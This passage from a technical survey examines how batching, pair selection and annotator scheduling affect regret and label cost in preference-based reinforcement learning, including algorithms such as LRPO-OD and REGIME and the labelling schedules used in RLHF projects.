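up to logarithms. The second term is the cost of batching, and about $\sqrt{T/(dH)}$ batches keep it below the first. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $dH\sqrt T + dHT/B$ for any algorithm with at least $(d-1)H/2$ preset batches, so regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires a number of batches that grows as $\sqrt T$.

If the agent uses the determinant rule instead, about $dH\log T$ policy switches suffice, which is fewer than the number of preset batches only when $T$ is large. With ten features and ten steps per run, and ignoring the factors these orders omit, a million steps need 100 preset batches or about 1,400 switches. Ten billion steps need 10,000 batches or about 2,300 switches. Wang and colleagues leave open how much regret is unavoidable for a given limit on switches.

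Their lower bound for preset batches doesn't automatically apply to trajectory preferences. In their setting, the environment may choose a different starting state for each run, much as an adversary chooses the options in a bandit problem. In LRPO's setting, the distribution of starting states and the set of policies are both fixed. Ruan and colleagues point out that their algorithm for independent draws can solve bandit problems with fixed options in $\log\log T$ batches, so LRPO's $d\log T$ may well be more than necessary.

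### A cap on LRPO's batches

Wang and colleagues turn a limit on switches into a setting for the determinant rule, and the same can be done with LRPO. If the team can afford $N$ batches, it can solve the earlier bound on their number for $C$:

$$1+C = \left(1+\frac{TX^2}{\lambda d}\right)^{d/N}.$$

The regret bound is then $\sqrt{1+C}$ times the sequential bound. For a million rounds, ten features and $X = \lambda = 1$, this factor is about 3.2 with a limit of 50 batches, 10 with 25 batches, 316 with 10 batches and 100,000 with 5 batches. The guarantee is therefore of little use below a few dozen batches.

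Actual regret may rise much less if the new information is spread over many directions. With five batches and evenly tested directions, each eigenvalue of the design matrix would be out of date by a factor of ten at most, making the estimated uncertainty 3.2 times too large rather than 100,000 times. But LRPO's random draws may not test the directions evenly. The bandit algorithms with $\log\log T$ updates achieve good coverage by eliminating options and deliberately exploring the rest. Doing this with policies requires the intractable search that RPO avoids.

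### One batch of labels

Zhan and colleagues accept that search in order to label only once. Their algorithm, REGIME, works as follows.

1. It explores the environment without any reward and learns a model that is accurate for every policy the agent might use.
2. It uses the model to find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that the design matrix records as untested, adds this difference to the matrix, and repeats the search until it has $N$ pairs of policies.
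3. It runs each pair of policies once and sends all $N$ trajectory pairs to annotators.
4. It fits the reward to the labels and plans a policy for it.

The search in step 2 needs no labels, because the model predicts each policy's average features. The same trajectories can even be used for several tasks with different rewards, as long as the rewards are linear in the same features.

When states and actions are finite, REGIME needs on the order of $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, ignoring the horizon and logarithms. The number of labels doesn't depend on the number of states. But learning the model takes about $|S|^2|A|d/\varepsilon^2$ additional pairs of trajectories, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With twenty states, four actions, ten features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\kappa$ at its minimum of 4, that is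 1.6 million pairs for the model and 160,000 labels. Collecting that many pairs might be easy in a simulator but is infeasible on a physical robot.

Step 2 takes most of the computation. Zhan and colleagues suggest gradient ascent, which can get stuck at a pair of policies that is only locally most informative. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that the guarantee relies on an intractable maximisation. By the proven bounds, REGIME needs fewer labels than their pure-exploration variant of RPO when $\kappa$ is below $d$, but about 2,200 times as many when $\kappa = 22{,}028$ and there are ten features.

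A single batch also has to cover all directions equally well, including those that matter only for bad policies, so regret can be high during collection. If the learner loses a constant amount in each of $T^{2/3}$ exploratory rounds and then follows the resulting policy, which loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per round, total regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, the same as for one wait in the bandit table.

### The missing lower bound for trajectories

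None of the papers discussed here proves how many batches are necessary for learning from trajectory preferences. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a result that achieving regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires at least order $T$ labels in the worst case. This result sets a minimum number of labels but doesn't restrict how many batches they arrive in.

A lower bound might come from dueling bandits. If each trajectory has only one step and each of $K$ actions has its own feature, comparing trajectories is the same as comparing actions. A lower bound for dueling bandits would then also hold for trajectories if its hard examples fit the Bradley–Terry model. The hard examples of Agarwal and colleagues satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, but these conditions also allow preferences that the Bradley–Terry model excludes, so the examples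 would need checking or rebuilding. Even then, the bound would not show whether the number of batches has to grow with the number of features, as it does in LRPO.

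## Choosing which pairs in a batch to label

LRPO-OD, the full algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collects batches as LRPO does but then selects which pairs to label. OD stands for optimal design, the branch of statistics that the selection method comes from.

### Why batches repeat themselves

An agent that receives a label after every comparison can switch to another feature once it has learned enough about one. Within a batch, LRPO draws every weight vector from the same Gaussian, so it keeps exploring whatever was uncertain when the batch began. In the cart example, after ten labelled comparisons of time upright, the design matrix has entries of 11 for time upright and 1 for force, so the draws differ mainly in their weight on force. With $C = 9$, the agent can collect ten pairs that differ by 1 in force before the batch closes. The first pair doubles the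 determinant, but the tenth raises it by only 10 per cent.

The same problem arises when a program picks a batch from a large pool of possible comparisons. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out that if the program ranks comparisons by how informative each is on its own, the top ten may be nearly identical. Once annotators have answered one, the other nine add little. Finding the best batch as a whole is infeasible because there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten comparisons from a shortlist of 200.

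### D-optimal design

A D-optimal design is a choice of measurements that makes the determinant of the design matrix as large as possible. In its basic form it is a distribution $p$ over the available measurements that maximises

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_x p(x)\, x x^\top\Big).$$

Suppose the only available feature differences are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Measuring each half the time gives a diagonal matrix with entries 0.5 and 0.5 and a determinant of 0.25. A nine-to-one split gives a determinant of 0.09. A D-optimal design also minimises the largest squared uncertainty among the available measurements, and this minimum equals the number of features (Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, 1960). In this example, the largest squared uncertainty is 2 under the even split and 10 under the nine-to-one split. A D-optimal design is therefore also a G-optimal design, the kind that many strictly batched bandit algorithms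 use.

LRPO-OD has a finite batch, so it needs whole numbers of labels. If $n_x$ is the number of labels for pair $x$ and the batch holds $n$ pairs, the ideal selection solves

$$\max_{\{n_x\}} \; \log\det\Big(V_s + \sum_x n_x\, x x^\top\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x n_x = n.$$

This is a hard combinatorial problem, so LRPO-OD uses a greedy procedure.

1. It starts from $V_s$, the design matrix of the comparisons that already have labels.
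2. It finds the stored pair that would raise the determinant most, which is the pair with the largest $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$. It adds this pair to a list and updates $V$. The pair stays available, so it can go on the list again.
3. It repeats step 2 until the determinant reaches $\det W_t$, the value that labelling every pair once would give, or until the list is as long as the batch.
4. It sends the whole list to the annotators.

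None of the first three steps uses a label from the current batch, so annotators can still work in parallel.

### Ten pairs, seven labels

Suppose the design matrix starts as the identity and a batch holds nine pairs with feature difference $(1,0)$, then one with $(0,1)$. With $C = 9$, the batch closes after the tenth pair. Labelling all ten gives a matrix with diagonal entries 10 and 2, so its determinant is 20. If the greedy procedure breaks ties in favour of $(1,0)$, it reaches this determinant as follows.

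| Label | Pair | Entries of $V$ | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,0)$ | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 | $(0,1)$ | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 | $(1,0)$ | 3 and 2 | 6 |
| 4 | $(0,1)$ | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| 5 | $(1,0)$ | 4 and 3 | 12 |
| 6 | $(0,1)$ | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| 7 | $(1,0)$ | 5 and 4 | 20 |

Seven selected labels give the same determinant as labelling all ten pairs once, and three of the seven go to the single $(0,1)$ pair. Ignoring changes in $\beta$, the confidence ellipsoid has the same area in both cases but a different shape. Labelling every pair gives half-axes of $0.32\beta$ and $0.71\beta$, while the selected labels give $0.45\beta$ and $0.50\beta$.

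The saving is possible only because a pair can be labeled more than once. Each additional comparison with a nonzero feature difference raises the determinant, so if every pair could get only one label, no smaller selection could match the determinant of the whole batch, and the procedure would always select all ten pairs.

Repeats help only if the answers are independent. The Bradley–Terry model treats each label as a new random draw, but a person who sees the same two recordings three times will probably remember the first answer and repeat it. The three labels then carry about as much information as one. The matrix's effective entries would be 5 and 2, its determinant would be 10 instead of 20, and the team would have done better to label all ten pairs. The three labels should therefore come from different annotators, which requires at least three annotators and assumes that they all share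 the same $\theta^*$.

The saving also shrinks once the design matrix is balanced. Suppose both entries start at 100 and the agent again produces about nine pairs of one kind for each pair of the other. With $C = 1$, the batch closes after 93 pairs and the greedy procedure selects 84 labels, which saves only 10 per cent. With $C = 9$, the batch closes after 588 pairs and the procedure selects 433 labels, which saves 26 per cent. If a large design matrix is perfectly balanced and all feature differences have the same length, selection can save at most about $1 - \log(1+C)/C$ of the labels, or 31 per cent for $C = 1$. This limit does not depend on the number of features.

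Pairs of different lengths allow larger savings, but these can be misleading. Suppose there is one feature with a true weight of 1, the design matrix starts at 1, and a batch holds nine pairs that differ by 1 and one that differs by 3. Labelling all ten raises the matrix to 19. The greedy procedure also reaches 19 by labelling the long pair twice. However, annotators nearly always agree on that pair because its reward gap is 3. The finer measure described earlier, which weights each comparison by the slope of $\sigma$, gives about 0.41 for each label on the long pair and 0.20 for each label on a short one. The two selected labels total 0.81 and all ten total 2.18, so the selection keeps only 37 per cent of the information, although the determinants are equal.

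### An error in the count of batches

Selection also affects the number of batches, because the next batch starts from the matrix of selected labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* claims in Lemma D.1 that greedy selection makes the determinant at least $1/(1-1/e) \approx 1.58$ times as large as labelling every pair once would. If that were true, selection would reduce the maximum number of batches.

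A batch of identical pairs is a counterexample. The greedy procedure can only choose the same pair repeatedly, and it stops when the determinant equals that of the full batch. In the earlier example with a single feature, where every pair differs by 1, 12 batches close in 10,000 rounds, but the bound in Lemma D.1 allows only 7.

The factor comes from a misapplied theorem about greedy selection, which Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. It covers gains with diminishing returns. The gain here is the increase in the logarithm of the determinant,

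$$g(S) = \log\det\Big(V_s + \sum_{x \in S} x x^\top\Big) - \log\det V_s,$$

where $S$ is a list of pairs that may contain repeats. Adding a pair $x$ increases $g$ by $\log(1 + \|x\|^2_{V^{-1}})$, which can only get smaller as $V$ grows. Suppose the best possible list has $n$ labels. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of its pairs closes at least $1/n$ of the remaining distance to the best gain, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After $n$ choices, the remaining distance is at most $(1-1/n)^n \le 1/e$ of the best gain. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63 per cent, of the best gain. The theorem gives a fraction below 1 of a logarithm, and Lemma D.1 turns it into a factor above 1 on the determinant.

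The following correction is an original calculation, not a result from the paper. When a batch closes, $\det W_t$ exceeds $(1+C)\det V_s$, so labelling every pair once would give a gain of more than $\log(1+C)$. If the greedy procedure stops because it has reached $\det W_t$, it has at least the same gain. If it runs out of labels first, its gain is at least $1-1/e$ times as large, because labelling every pair once is among the lists it competes with. Each closing therefore multiplies $\det V$ by at least $(1+C)^{1-1/e}$. The selected labels never outnumber the rounds, so the earlier trace argument still applies, and the number of closings $N$ satisfies

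$$N \le \frac{1}{1-1/e} \cdot \frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\, \log\left(1 + \frac{TX^2}{\lambda d}\right).$$

This is about 1.58 times the bound for LRPO without selection. With ten features, 10,000 rounds, $X = \lambda = 1$ and $C = 1$, the limit is 157 batches. It would be 59 under Lemma D.1 and 99 under the paper's main theorem, which doesn't use the lemma's extra factor.

The main theorem's bound would be correct if greedy selection always reached $\det W_t$, but the determinant it reaches can be slightly smaller. Suppose the matrix starts as the identity and the batch holds pairs with feature differences $(1,0)$, $(0.57, 0.57)$ and $(0.57, -0.57)$. Labelling each pair once gives a determinant of 4.37. The greedy procedure uses its three labels on $(1,0)$ twice and then one of the other two, and reaches only 4.30. Labelling every pair once whenever the greedy procedure runs out of labels would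 prevent this shortfall, and the bound of 99 would then hold.

The guarantee must apply to the gain in each batch, but the paper's regret proof applies it to the whole logarithm of the determinant. After 10,000 evenly spread comparisons in ten dimensions, this logarithm is about 69.1, and a batch with $C = 1$ raises it to 69.8. A guarantee of 63 per cent of 69.8 is about 44, which is less than its value before the batch. When the guarantee applies to the gain, selection multiplies the leading term of the regret bound by at most $\sqrt{1.58}$, or about 1.26, so the proof's error doesn't affect how regret grows with $T$.

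### Batches chosen for diversity

Robotics researchers began selecting batches for another reason, which was to reduce the time annotators spent waiting for the program. An existing method searched for the most informative comparison after every answer, which took 79 to 189 seconds in five simulated tasks. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) instead generated 500,000 random comparisons in advance, shortlisted the 200 most informative, and selected ten at a time. This took about 4 to 6 seconds per comparison.

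The paper tested four ways to pick ten comparisons from the shortlist. The simplest took the ten most informative. Two others grouped comparisons into ten clusters and took a central member of each. One of these clustered the whole shortlist, and the other clustered only the comparisons on its outer edge. The fourth, successive elimination, repeatedly found the two most similar comparisons and discarded the less informative one until ten were left.

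In a simple simulation with noisy answers, choosing comparisons one at a time gave the most accurate weights for a given number of labels. Successive elimination was best among the batch methods on average, and taking the ten most informative comparisons was worst. Bıyık and Sadigh also asked ten people to answer 150 comparisons each for a driving task and a throwing task. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable throws.

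The theoretical guarantee does not account for the benefit of diversity within a batch. For a batch of ten comparisons, it assumes that one is as good as the comparison a sequential method would choose and that the other nine are worthless. The batch method may therefore need ten times as many labels as the sequential method, but it does not have to wait for answers more times.

Bıyık and colleagues extended this work in 2024 with determinantal point processes, probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items. Each comparison $i$ has a score $q_i$ for how informative it would be, and each two comparisons have a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing comparisons 1 and 2 together is proportional to

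$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2),$$

the determinant of a two-by-two matrix. Larger batches use a larger matrix in the same way. The program builds its batch greedily, adding the comparison that increases this determinant most.

They tested the method in five simulated tasks with 100 random reward functions each, again choosing ten comparisons at a time from 500,000 candidates. After 60 comparisons, or 90 in the spacecraft landing task, they compared how quickly each method had found the true weights. The new method was significantly better than all the others in four tasks, and successive elimination was best in the landing task. Taking the ten most informative comparisons came last overall. Selecting a batch took less than 4 seconds per comparison, while the sequential method took 36 to 146 seconds in four of the tasks and was too slow to test in the fifth. Both papers acknowledge that part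 of this difference arises because the sequential method constructed each comparison from scratch instead of choosing from a prepared pool.

Both methods maximise a determinant, but only LRPO-OD can select the same pair twice. Its determinant grows when a pair is repeated, whereas in a determinantal point process two identical comparisons have a similarity of 1 and so a joint probability of 0. Ruling out repeats was right for these tests because the simulated users made no errors and would have given the same answer every time. With noisy annotators, it would rule out the repeats that LRPO-OD relies on. The 2024 study's scores also improve on LRPO-OD's criterion by measuring how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights, so a comparison with a predictable answer scores low even if its feature difference is large.

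Bıyık and colleagues also varied the batch size in the driving task. They report that larger batches reduce computing time per comparison but make each label less useful, because more of the pairs are chosen using old answers. Since the first answers are the most informative, they suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them over time, which the determinant rule does automatically.

These studies measure how well the program recovers the weights. The comparisons came from trajectories with random actions, no policy was being improved, and bad trajectories carried no penalty. LRPO-OD applies batch selection to an agent that accumulates regret as it generates its own trajectories, so it can select only from trajectories its policies have produced.

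### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

An agent can also decide about each pair as it arrives. Wu and Sun draw two weight vectors, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, from a Gaussian around the current estimate and request a label only if the two disagree enough on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\langle \theta_0 - \theta_1,\, x \rangle\big| > \epsilon.$$

They suggest estimating this average from many draws, but it has a closed form when the reward is linear. If the Gaussian has covariance $\sigma_r^2 V^{-1}$, the average is $(2/\sqrt\pi)\,\sigma_r \|x\|_{V^{-1}}$, which is the uncertainty of the comparison times a constant. In the cart example with entries 11 and 1 and $\sigma_r = 1$, the average is 0.34 for a comparison of time upright and 1.13 for one of force. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would ask only about force.

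The estimate $\hat\theta$ cancels out of the rule, so the agent can apply it without waiting for earlier labels. Wu and Sun's algorithm still needs each label to choose its next policy, but a lazy agent could use the same rule within a batch, requesting at most one label per pair. In the batch of nine $(1,0)$ pairs and one $(0,1)$ pair, an agent that queries a pair whenever $\|x\|^2_{V^{-1}}$ exceeds 0.3 would query the first three pairs and the last. Those four labels give a determinant of 8, compared with 20 for LRPO-OD's seven. The threshold rule uses fewer labels but gives a less accurate estimate, while LRPO-OD is designed to match the determinant from full labelling.

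Wu and Sun prove how much this exchange costs. A higher threshold adds a term of order $\epsilon T \sqrt d$ to the regret bound, while the number of labels is at most of order $d^4(\kappa + B^2)^2/\epsilon^2$. If the threshold is $\epsilon = T^{-\beta}$, regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of labels as $T^{2\beta}$. For a million rounds, and ignoring all other factors, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Growth of regret | Growth of labels | Regret for $T = 10^6$ | Labels for $T = 10^6$ |
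|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 31,623 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | $T^{1/2}$ | $T$ | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The omitted factors are large. With ten features, $\kappa = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound on the number of labels is at least 16 million before counting logarithmic factors, so it doesn't guarantee any saving in a run of a million rounds.

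Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, apply a similar rule to language models. They treat each prompt as a context and each response as an option, and request a label only if the uncertainty $\|x\|_{V^{-1}}$ exceeds a threshold. Their theorem assumes that every inferior response is worse than the best one by at least $\Delta$. The agent then only needs to detect differences of size $\Delta$, which allows a threshold of order $\Delta/\sqrt d$. Each labelled comparison therefore has a squared uncertainty of at least order $\Delta^2/d$, and the elliptical potential limits the sum of these squares to order $d$, up to logarithms. Dividing the two bounds the number of labels at order $d^2/\Delta^2$, regardless of how long the run is.

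The regret bound of Ji and colleagues, of order $d^2/\Delta$, doesn't grow with the number of rounds $T$ either, but it counts only one of the two responses. Their algorithm chooses the other, the comparator, at random, which they justify by noting that users pick the response they prefer. Its regret would generally grow in proportion to $T$ under the definition used for RPO and LRPO, which includes the comparator.

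The experiment used a modified version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. When the model is confident about a comparison, the modified version uses the model's own prediction in place of a label. On a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, it needed about half as many labels as the original method and scored 0.35 per cent higher on a set of standard benchmarks. That difference is too small to show that the model was better, but it suggests that the missing labels did little harm.

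### When saving labels must cost regret

No selection method can guarantee large savings in labels on every problem. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Sekhari and colleagues that, in the worst case, regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires at least order $T$ labels.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two policies differ in value by $\Delta$. Labels are noisy, so telling which policy is better takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ of them. With $n$ labels, a gap of about $1/\sqrt n$ can go undetected, and an agent that runs the wrong policy for all $T$ rounds loses about $T/\sqrt n$. To keep this loss near $\sqrt T$, the agent needs about $T$ labels. Over a million rounds, this means detecting a gap of about 0.001, at which annotators prefer the better policy's trajectory only about 50.025 per cent of the time. With $n = T^{2\beta}$ labels, the loss is $T^{1-\beta}$, which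 is the trade-off that Wu and Sun achieve.

The worst case requires a gap that shrinks as the run gets longer, but on a given task the gap may be fixed. With ten features and a gap of 0.1, Ji and colleagues' bound is on the order of 10,000 labels, whether the run has a million rounds or a billion. With a gap of 0.001, the bound is on the order of 100 million labels, so it guarantees no saving in a run of a million rounds.

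LRPO-OD doesn't use the gap this way. It has no threshold below which it stops requesting labels, and it still matches the determinant of full labelling in every batch that closes. If the mix of pairs stays about the same, it saves a roughly constant share of the labels, so the total still grows in proportion to $T$. The lower bound permits such savings, and experiments with LRPO-OD show that they can be large, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove no upper bound on the number of labels below one per pair.

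## How much time many annotators save

When a batch closes, all its pairs can go to annotators at once, but the agent still has to wait once per batch. Suppose $n$ annotators each take $s$ minutes per label. They finish a batch of $m$ pairs in $m/n$ turns, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one turn. For $T$ labels in $B$ batches, labelling therefore takes at most

$$s\left(\frac{T}{n} + B\right)$$

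minutes. If each label must precede the next question, labelling takes $sT$ minutes, however many annotators there are.

Suppose 10,000 labels take one minute each and are collected in 99 batches, the limit derived earlier for ten features and $C = 1$. Fifty annotators then need at most $200 + 99 = 299$ minutes, or about 5 hours, while one annotator would need about 167 hours.

| Annotators | Labelling time at most | Speed-up at least |
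|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3 hours | 9 |
| 50 | 5.0 hours | 33 |
| 100 | 3.3 hours | 50 |
| 500 | 2.0 hours | 84 |
| No limit | 1.7 hours | 101 |

Every batch takes at least $s$ minutes, so the total can't fall below $sB$ and the speed-up can't exceed $T/B$, which is 101 here. Going from 50 to 100 annotators saves up to 100 minutes, but going from 100 to 200 saves only another 50.

The minimum time of $sB$ matters most when each label takes a long time. If each comparison takes an hour to read, 99 batches take at least 99 hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes an extreme case in which very long documents took so long to read that having people annotate them was largely impractical. Meta relied mainly on synthetic examples instead.

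The table gives both learners the same number of labels. With $C = 1$, however, the lazy learner's bound guarantees the same accuracy only after twice as many rounds. The lazy learner collects 20,000 labels in at most 109 batches, so fifty annotators need up to 8.5 hours, which is still about 20 times less than the other learner's 167 hours.

### The time policy training takes

Lazy labelling removes little of the remaining work. Refitting the reward takes only seconds with ten features, but LRPO still trains a policy in every round and a comparator for every batch.

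Suppose each policy takes one minute to train. RPO then needs 10,000 minutes for training and 10,000 for labelling, or 333 hours in total. LRPO with fifty annotators needs up to 10,099 minutes for training and 299 for labelling, or 173 hours in total. The speed-up is less than twofold, and no number of annotators can raise it above two.

One annotator would be almost as fast as many here. If the team doesn't select pairs, every pair in a closed batch needs a label, so the annotator can start on each pair as soon as it exists and finish while the next policy trains. Only the last label of each batch causes a wait, and the run takes about 170 hours. Extra annotators save substantial time only if labelling a pair takes longer than producing one. LRPO-OD selects pairs after the batch closes, so its annotators can't start early.

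Fifty computers training each batch's policies in parallel would need about 5 hours over the whole run. With fifty annotators as well, the total is about 10 hours, not counting the time to run the policies. On a single physical robot, 20,000 trajectories of one minute each take 333 hours, and adding annotators or computers would not shorten that.

### Slow annotators and irregular batches

The formula assumes that every label takes equally long. In practice, the agent waits for the slowest annotator in each batch. Suppose one label in a hundred takes an hour because the annotator is on a break. The average time per label rises only from 1 minute to 1.6 minutes. But if each of the 99 batches holds 101 pairs, about 63 batches contain at least one slow label, so the run takes about 60 hours longer.

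The team can reduce this delay by giving a late pair to a second annotator and using whichever answer comes first. However, if one of the two possible answers is quicker to give, this rule favours it. Dropping late pairs is riskier, because the slowest comparisons are probably the close or complicated ones. A similar problem arises when language models generate training data. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes from its analysis systems that filter responses by completion time, because such filters can favour short responses.

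Small early batches also leave annotators idle. In the earlier example where the comparisons test ten directions in turn, 90 batches close within 10,000 rounds, and the first 53 hold at most fifty pairs each, 714 in total. Fifty annotators take 53 minutes to label these pairs, but would take 15 if they all had work throughout. Labelling the whole run takes about 4 hours, somewhat less than the formula's limit of 5, but most annotators have nothing to do for most of the first hour.

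The calculation also assumes that annotators are available whenever a batch closes. If they meet once a day, 99 batches take 99 working days, even though most sessions would last only a few minutes. In *Multinomial Logit Bandit with Low Switching Cost*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2020) give the time a crowd takes to answer as a reason for limiting the number of rounds in crowdsourcing.

In a related problem, a shop chooses which of $N$ products to display and learns from what customers buy. An algorithm that isn't given the number of customers $T$ in advance changes the display on the order of $N \log T$ times, while one that is given $T$ needs only about $N \log\log T$ changes. For ten products and 10,000 customers, these expressions are about 133 and 37, ignoring constants. Choosing products to display differs from comparing trajectories, but the result suggests that a team may need fewer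 rounds of labelling if it fixes the length of the project first.

The determinant rule also makes shifts and hiring hard to plan, because the date and size of each batch aren't known in advance. A team could keep collecting pairs after the rule fires until the next scheduled session, but the determinant would then exceed its threshold, which would affect the regret guarantee in the same way as a larger $C$.

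### When annotators want different things

In all these calculations, annotators are interchangeable. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also make them interchangeable by assuming a single $\theta^*$. Bıyık and colleagues recommend sharing a batch among several people only if they have the same or similar preferences.

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not lasting differences in taste. Suppose trajectories A and B keep the pole upright equally long, but B uses two more units of force. Four fifths of the annotators mildly dislike force, with a weight of −0.5, so A is better by 1 for them and they choose it 73 per cent of the time. The others strongly prefer forceful movement, with a weight of 3, so B is better by 6 for them and they almost never choose A.

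Together, the annotators choose A about 58.5 per cent of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels gives A a reward 0.34 higher than B's, but the annotators' own rewards are on average 0.4 higher for B. More labels only make the agent more certain of the 0.34 estimate. A team might reasonably side with the majority, but it can't interpret the fitted reward as the annotators' average reward.

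Sending batches to different people adds another problem. In the single-feature example, where batches double in size, the estimate mostly reflects the preferences of whoever labelled the latest batch. With ten evenly tested features, the latest group has much less influence. But if the morning shift mostly labels comparisons of force and the evening shift mostly labels comparisons of time upright, the estimate combines one group's view of force with the other's view of time upright, and may not match anyone's preferences.

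Assigning the pairs in each batch to annotators at random avoids this mixture. Recording who gave each label also lets the team fit separate weights for different people, although each set of weights is then fitted to fewer labels. Random assignment helps little with the earliest batches in the ten-feature example, which each hold only two pairs and so reflect the views of at most two people.

Real annotation projects have uneven and changing workforces. When Anthropic collected preferences between language model responses for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), about twenty workers supplied some 80 per cent of the data at the time the company was choosing whom to keep. The pool changed during the project and its quality probably improved, which the researchers say made it harder to judge whether regular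 updates had helped.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. The two groups may have wanted different things, but noise alone could also explain the figure. If two people share a reward function and every pair has a reward gap of about 1.1, each person picks the better response with probability 0.755, and they agree $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 63$ per cent of the time.

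Asking the same people again, once they have forgotten their answers, would help to separate the two explanations. If people repeated their own answers 90 per cent of the time but agreed with each other only 63 per cent of the time, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences between them. The repeated labels in LRPO-OD can't provide this test when they come from different annotators.

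### Using labels as they arrive

A team can avoid waiting for whole batches by using each label as soon as it arrives. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by running three processes at the same time. One trained the policy on the current reward estimate, another sent people pairs of short clips to compare, and the third refitted the reward estimate to the answers received so far.

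People compared clips of 1 to 2 seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels took about 5 hours of work, while training took about a day. Adding annotators could therefore have shortened the run only a little.

Because labelling was asynchronous, the results depended on when people worked. Progress on one simulated robot was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may be due to labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors, or uneven labelling rates that concentrated labels on a narrow range of situations.

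Their schedule also distributes human work differently from LRPO's. The labelling rate falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed in training, so annotators are busiest at the start, when they would have almost nothing to do in parallel under LRPO.

In the earlier example of 10,000 labels, a steady supply of pairs would keep fifty annotators busy for 200 minutes instead of up to 299. The cost is that about 49 other labels are missing whenever the agent chooses a new policy. A simple way to keep a regret guarantee under this delay is to run fifty separate copies of RPO in rotation. Each copy waits for its own label while the other 49 take their turns. If the bound for one learner is $K\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, the bound for all fifty is

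$$50 \cdot K\sqrt{T/50} = \sqrt{50}\,K\sqrt T,$$

about 7.1 times as large. LRPO's factor is 1.41 for $C = 1$.

The copies do badly because they don't share labels. A single learner that uses every available label should lose much less. Suppose the comparisons test ten directions evenly and 49 labels are always missing. After 100 rounds, each eigenvalue of the design matrix is about 6 instead of the 11 it would be with every label, so the estimated uncertainty is about a third too large. After 10,000 rounds, each eigenvalue is about 996 instead of 1,001, and the missing labels hardly matter. Under LRPO with $C = 1$, the estimated uncertainty is up to about 3.5 per cent too large near the end of every long batch, however late in the run.

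This calculation suggests that a fixed delay is harmful mainly at the start. It covers only the uncertainty terms and isn't a regret bound for asynchronous preference learning. It also doesn't account for the bias that arises when labelling time depends on the answer.

### Asynchronous computation

In reinforcement learning for language models, "asynchronous" usually refers to the scheduling of computers, not annotators. *DORA* (2026) explains that in synchronous training, the next step can't begin until the model has finished every response in the current one, so a few long responses leave many processors idle. Asynchronous systems let generation and training overlap, as long as the policy that generated a response is at most a set number of versions old.

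As with labelling, this saves time but means acting on older information. *LlamaRL* (2025) runs generation and training in parallel and reports that the outdated responses have a negligible effect on results after a correction. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing a longer lag slowed early learning, most clearly at eight versions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that looser synchronisation could make it easier to spread a run over several data centres.

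Asynchronous training does not shorten the wait for human labels. It generates data with an out-of-date policy, whereas LRPO uses an out-of-date reward estimate. A developer can combine the two methods by collecting human labels in batches and then training the policy asynchronously with the resulting reward model. But if labelling takes six days of a weekly cycle and training takes one, doubling the speed of training saves only half a day.

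### How laboratories have scheduled labelling

Large language model projects have collected preferences in batches on a calendar schedule. In the final phase of their project, Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. They trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the old one. If each retraining took a day, retraining after every comparison would have taken about 60 years.

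They also showed workers several versions of the model at once. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, and using several versions partly offset this loss in the new comparisons.

Meta followed a similar schedule for *Llama 2* (2023). It collected over 1.4 million comparisons in fourteen weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of its chat model. The batches grew as more annotators joined, and averaged about 100,000 comparisons. At one minute per comparison, an average batch would take about 42 people a full work week. The real workload must have been greater, since annotators also wrote the prompts.

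Meta collected new comparisons with the latest chat model before each round of tuning. As the model improved, its responses became less like those the reward model had learned from, and the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds, each with new preference annotations.

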